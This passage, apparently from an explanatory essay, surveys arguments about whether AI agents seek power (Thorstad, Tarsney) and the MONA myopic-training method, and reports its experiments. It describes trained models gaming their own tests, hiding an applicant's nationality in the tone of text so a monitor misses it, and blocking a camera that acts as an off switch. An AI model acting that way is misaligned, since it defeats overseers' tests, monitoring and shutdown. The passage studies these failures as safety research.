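Thorstad's other main objection is to the counting of reward functions. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her could in principle have those values swapped, but that doesn't mean that person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list multiplies the number of bad permutations without making the person any more likely to have one. Similarly, an AI that has learned its values from reasonable training data may be far from most permutations of them. *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier working paper by Thorstad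 (2024), makes the related complaint that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. He argues that the theorems show, at most, that designers must use some judgement.

Krakovna and Kramar's result offers a partial reply, which is that permutations might matter after training because the data leave some rewards undetermined. But Thorstad disputes their assumption that training picks among the remaining goals at random. Whether training on familiar situations constrains an agent's goals in new ones is an empirical question that can't be answered by counting more outcomes.

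The working paper also describes a "wise fool" problem: agents in the models are intelligent enough to overpower humanity, but their minds are represented with simple reinforcement learning. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem weakens this objection because it covers decision procedures of any complexity. It doesn't remove the related worry that a sophisticated agent may understand and care about the reasons against seizing power.

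Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea in a different framework. His agents face finite decision trees and care only about the final outcome, so γ plays no role. He assumes we know nothing about an agent's goals except that it is not indifferent between all outcomes. If one branch offers every probability distribution over outcomes that another offers, plus others, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first branch extends the range of distributions in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it.

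Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts which one an agent is more likely to choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

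| Agent's utilities | Rule one out | Make one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the rest 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. To predict the choice, we need to know which kind of agent is more common, even with a longer horizon. The earlier comparison of states W and Q had the same problem, because the discount factor at which they switch order depends on how rare rewarding states are.

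Tarsney thinks the tendency is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would value that highly. The tendency may be of little use for prediction if agents live among many rivals and seeking power is risky. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza would all defer to whoever speaks up, each of them has complete power over the toppings.

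### Removing later rewards from training

If long horizons encourage unwanted plans, designers could train agents with short ones. The method that Farquhar and his co-authors propose, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), combines a short training horizon with advice about the long run. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm credits an action with the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, it credits each action only with

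immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. This is equivalent to training with γ = 0. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

Setting the horizon to one step is stricter than lowering γ. At any γ above zero, a large enough later reward could still justify the plan that leads to it, but with a one-step horizon, later rewards don't count at all. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using a causal diagram. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its present state, reward and approval. The MONA agent may still try to win approval by misleading the overseer.

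The researchers tested MONA against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Two of the experiments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high while its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA on the same rewards led to a lower measured reward but better code.

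In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities, and a monitor didn't notice. Changing only the stated nationality made its decisions much less accurate. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect it.

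The third test, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to the theory of power. The agent gets a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, the episode continues and it can push in both. Blocking the camera in effect disables an off switch to get more reward. With a horizon of one step and perfect approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera.

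These experiments support the claim that removing later rewards from training can remove plans that depend on them. They don't show that the trained agent has no long-range goals. Farquhar's team acknowledge that a model may have acquired a "character" elsewhere that pursues such plans anyway. The method also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Since a step can contain a long piece of work, a one-step horizon may still allow much planning.

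### When the approval looks far ahead

A greedy agent can act like a long-horizon one if its rewards already reflect the long run, so the source of MONA's approval matters as much as the length of the horizon. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated approval from the value of a policy that behaves as intended. That value included rewards many steps ahead, but along a plan that never blocked the camera.

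The MONA paper also reports a loan-task experiment in which approval was based on outcomes. For each summary, a frozen copy of the decision-maker completed the episode, and the episode's result became the approval. The hacking returned, even though the algorithm still optimised one step at a time. The model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries because the frozen copy responded to it. MONA protects against this only if approval depends on whether an action looks sensible to the overseer, not on what the action turns out to achieve.

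Because of this requirement, an agent trained this way will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and his co-authors doubt that MONA could have discovered move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and experts first took for a mistake. They expect MONA agents to earn less reward than ordinary ones almost by definition, and in 2025 they did not recommend the method for the systems of that time.

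Poor approval also reduces performance. In Camera Dropbox, adding noise to the approval made agents with very short horizons fail at the task, and they needed a longer horizon to succeed. At every noise level tested, some horizon was long enough for the task but too short for the hack. Designers would have to find such a horizon for each task, and the experiment does not show that one always exists.

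Heath studied what happens when the approval itself has to be learned. His baseline uses results that Farquhar's team released for agents trained with a neural network, and the last row comes from his own experiments.

| Training | Blocks the camera | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

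For the learned approval, he trained one model to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between the two predictions as the reward. None of these runs returned to frequent hacking. But they lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most agents failed at the task. An agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole has had little chance to learn the longer trick with the camera, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath attributes the low success rate to insufficient training and thinks the main challenge is to build learned approval that gives enough foresight without making hacking rewarding again.
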